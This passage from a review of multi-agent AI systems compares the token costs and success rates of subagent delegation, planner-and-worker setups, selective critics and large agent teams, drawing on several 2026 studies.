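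In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for tasks whose steps are known in advance. They draw a link between two steps when the later one depends on the earlier one, and look for "bridge edges", links whose removal would split the task into separate parts. A real agent does not know its future steps, so their system, SAIGE, predicts these links as it works. It starts a subagent only when the next part of the task seems to be connected to the rest by a single link.

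The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three other team methods, all with at most four agents. The last column gives SAIGE's total tokens divided by the single agent's.

| Task and model | Single agent | Other teams | SAIGE | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 | 1.06 |
| Command line, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 | 1.13 |
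| Writing a code repository, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 | 0.91 |
| Writing a code repository, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 | 1.07 |
| Research reports, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 | 0.98 |
| Research reports, GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 | 0.96 |
| Everyday tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 | 0.98 |
| Everyday tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 | 0.95 |

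This is close to an equal-budget comparison, although the researchers did not set it up as one. SAIGE used about as many tokens as the single agent and scored 3 to 4 points higher on research reports and 12 to 18 points higher on everyday tasks. It showed no reliable gain on the coding tasks, where the other teams always did worse than a single agent. The results fit those of Kim and colleagues, who also found little or no benefit in coding and large gains on tasks that are easy to divide.

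Total tokens slightly understate SAIGE's relative cost on research reports, where it generated nearly three times as many output tokens as the single agent. If almost all the input came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, and output cost five times as much as uncached input, SAIGE would cost about 19% more than the single agent.

The gain may also come from the fresh context rather than the second agent. A single agent that summarized or cleared its history at the same points might do as well, and Yuan and colleagues note that their cost analysis leaves out such compression. They also did not compare SAIGE with repeated attempts by one agent.

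### Strong planners with cheaper workers

Dividing a task also lets a cheaper model do most of the reading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes having Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, plan the work and delegate it to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, this combination achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding tool, gives scores of 86.8% at $18.53 per problem for the combination and 90.8% at $40.56 for Fable 5 alone.

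The same post cites an experiment by Lance Martin, an Anthropic employee, on an easier set of BrowseComp problems. Delegation cost 60% more than using Fable 5 alone and did not improve performance. Each problem in the full test requires reading about 31 million tokens, compared with 0.37 million in the easier set.

The post's example of a handoff helps explain the difference. At the prices of the time, a 2,000-token brief and a 2,000-token report together cost 14.4 cents, which covers one model writing each document and the other reading it. Having Sonnet 5 rather than Fable 5 read 500,000 tokens saves $4, far more than the handoff costs. If Sonnet 5 reads only 20,000 tokens, the saving is 16 cents, which barely covers the handoff.

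These savings come from a lower price per token, so they don't show that a planner and workers use tokens more efficiently. Testing that would also require running Sonnet 5 alone with a budget of $18.53 per problem.

### Review and critique over many steps

Agents can use more tokens reviewing and revising a program than writing its first version. Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenomics*, recorded 30 runs of ChatDev, a system in which GPT-5 agents play the staff of a software company. The tasks ranged from generating Fibonacci numbers to building a chess game. Code review, in which a reviewer and a programmer repeatedly discuss and revise the program, took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the first version. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens.

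Review's 59.4% share of the tokens is not enough to show that this way of reviewing is highly inefficient, as Salim and colleagues conclude. They report neither how many programs worked nor how well a single agent would have done. If review fixed most of the bugs, that could justify the tokens it used. Stopping some runs after one round of review and comparing the programs would help settle the question.

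The software that connects the roles also affects how many tokens they use. Orogat and colleagues had the same four roles (a planner and agents for flights, hotels and the budget) plan the same trip with GPT-4o mini. When a fixed program controlled which role acted next, the run took 4 calls and 183 tokens. When the planner delegated to the other roles through the CrewAI framework, the run took 7 calls and 3,140 tokens, about 17 times as many tokens.

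One way to reduce the cost of checking is to call the critic only at uncertain steps. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Their system, SAG, looks at the probabilities the model gives to the possible actions at each step. If they are spread over many actions, or the top two are almost equal, the same model with a critic's prompt suggests what to do. Otherwise, the agent takes its first choice. SAG also periodically trains the agent on its own successful runs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 134 tasks:

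| Method | Success (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 24.6 | 55,000 |
| Agent alone, with training | 30.2 | 57,000 |
| Critic at every step (LAC) | 61.2 | 339,000 |
| Critic at every step (LAC), with training | 74.2 | 341,000 |
| Critic at uncertain steps, with training (SAG) | 78.3 | 56,000 |

Training alone explains little of the gain. Calling the critic selectively worked at least as well as calling it at every step and used about a sixth of the tokens. SAG used few tokens partly because its successful runs were shorter and partly because the trained agent needed less help. Critic calls fell from 2.85 per task early in the test to 1.10 late in it. The table does not include a selective critic without training, so readers cannot tell from it how much selective critique would help an unchanged model. The token counts also exclude training.

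With Llama 3.1 8B, adding a critic at every step lowered the success rate from 51.5% to 44.0% and used more than eight times as many tokens as the agent alone. SAG raised the rate to 63.0%. A stronger model reduced the need for a critic. GPT-4.1 alone succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks, using 32,000 tokens per task, which was a higher success rate than SAG achieved with any of the three small models.

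### Large teams

No public report from late 2026 on a large agent team seems to give both how many tokens the team used and how a single agent did on the same task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds little systematic work that examines team size, coordination overhead and performance together in software development.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents had identical prompts and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per vulnerability.

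Much of this difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic told the independent agents to search only the core code, while the team could search anywhere and found about half of its vulnerabilities elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. A fairer control would let 45 independent agents search anywhere with the same 27 million tokens.

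The agents in the forum specialized without being told to. In another experiment, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game and assigned roles in some of the prompts. Some prompts specified groups such as core programming, art direction and play testing, and others put one agent in charge as chief executive. Neither approach made much difference compared with telling the agents to form their own teams. However, all the games were bad, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a modest benefit from roles.

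A further experiment tested whether agents can pool information that only some of them have. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%. Separate evidence therefore helps only if agents mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously. When all the evidence fits into one context, giving it to one agent avoids the problem.
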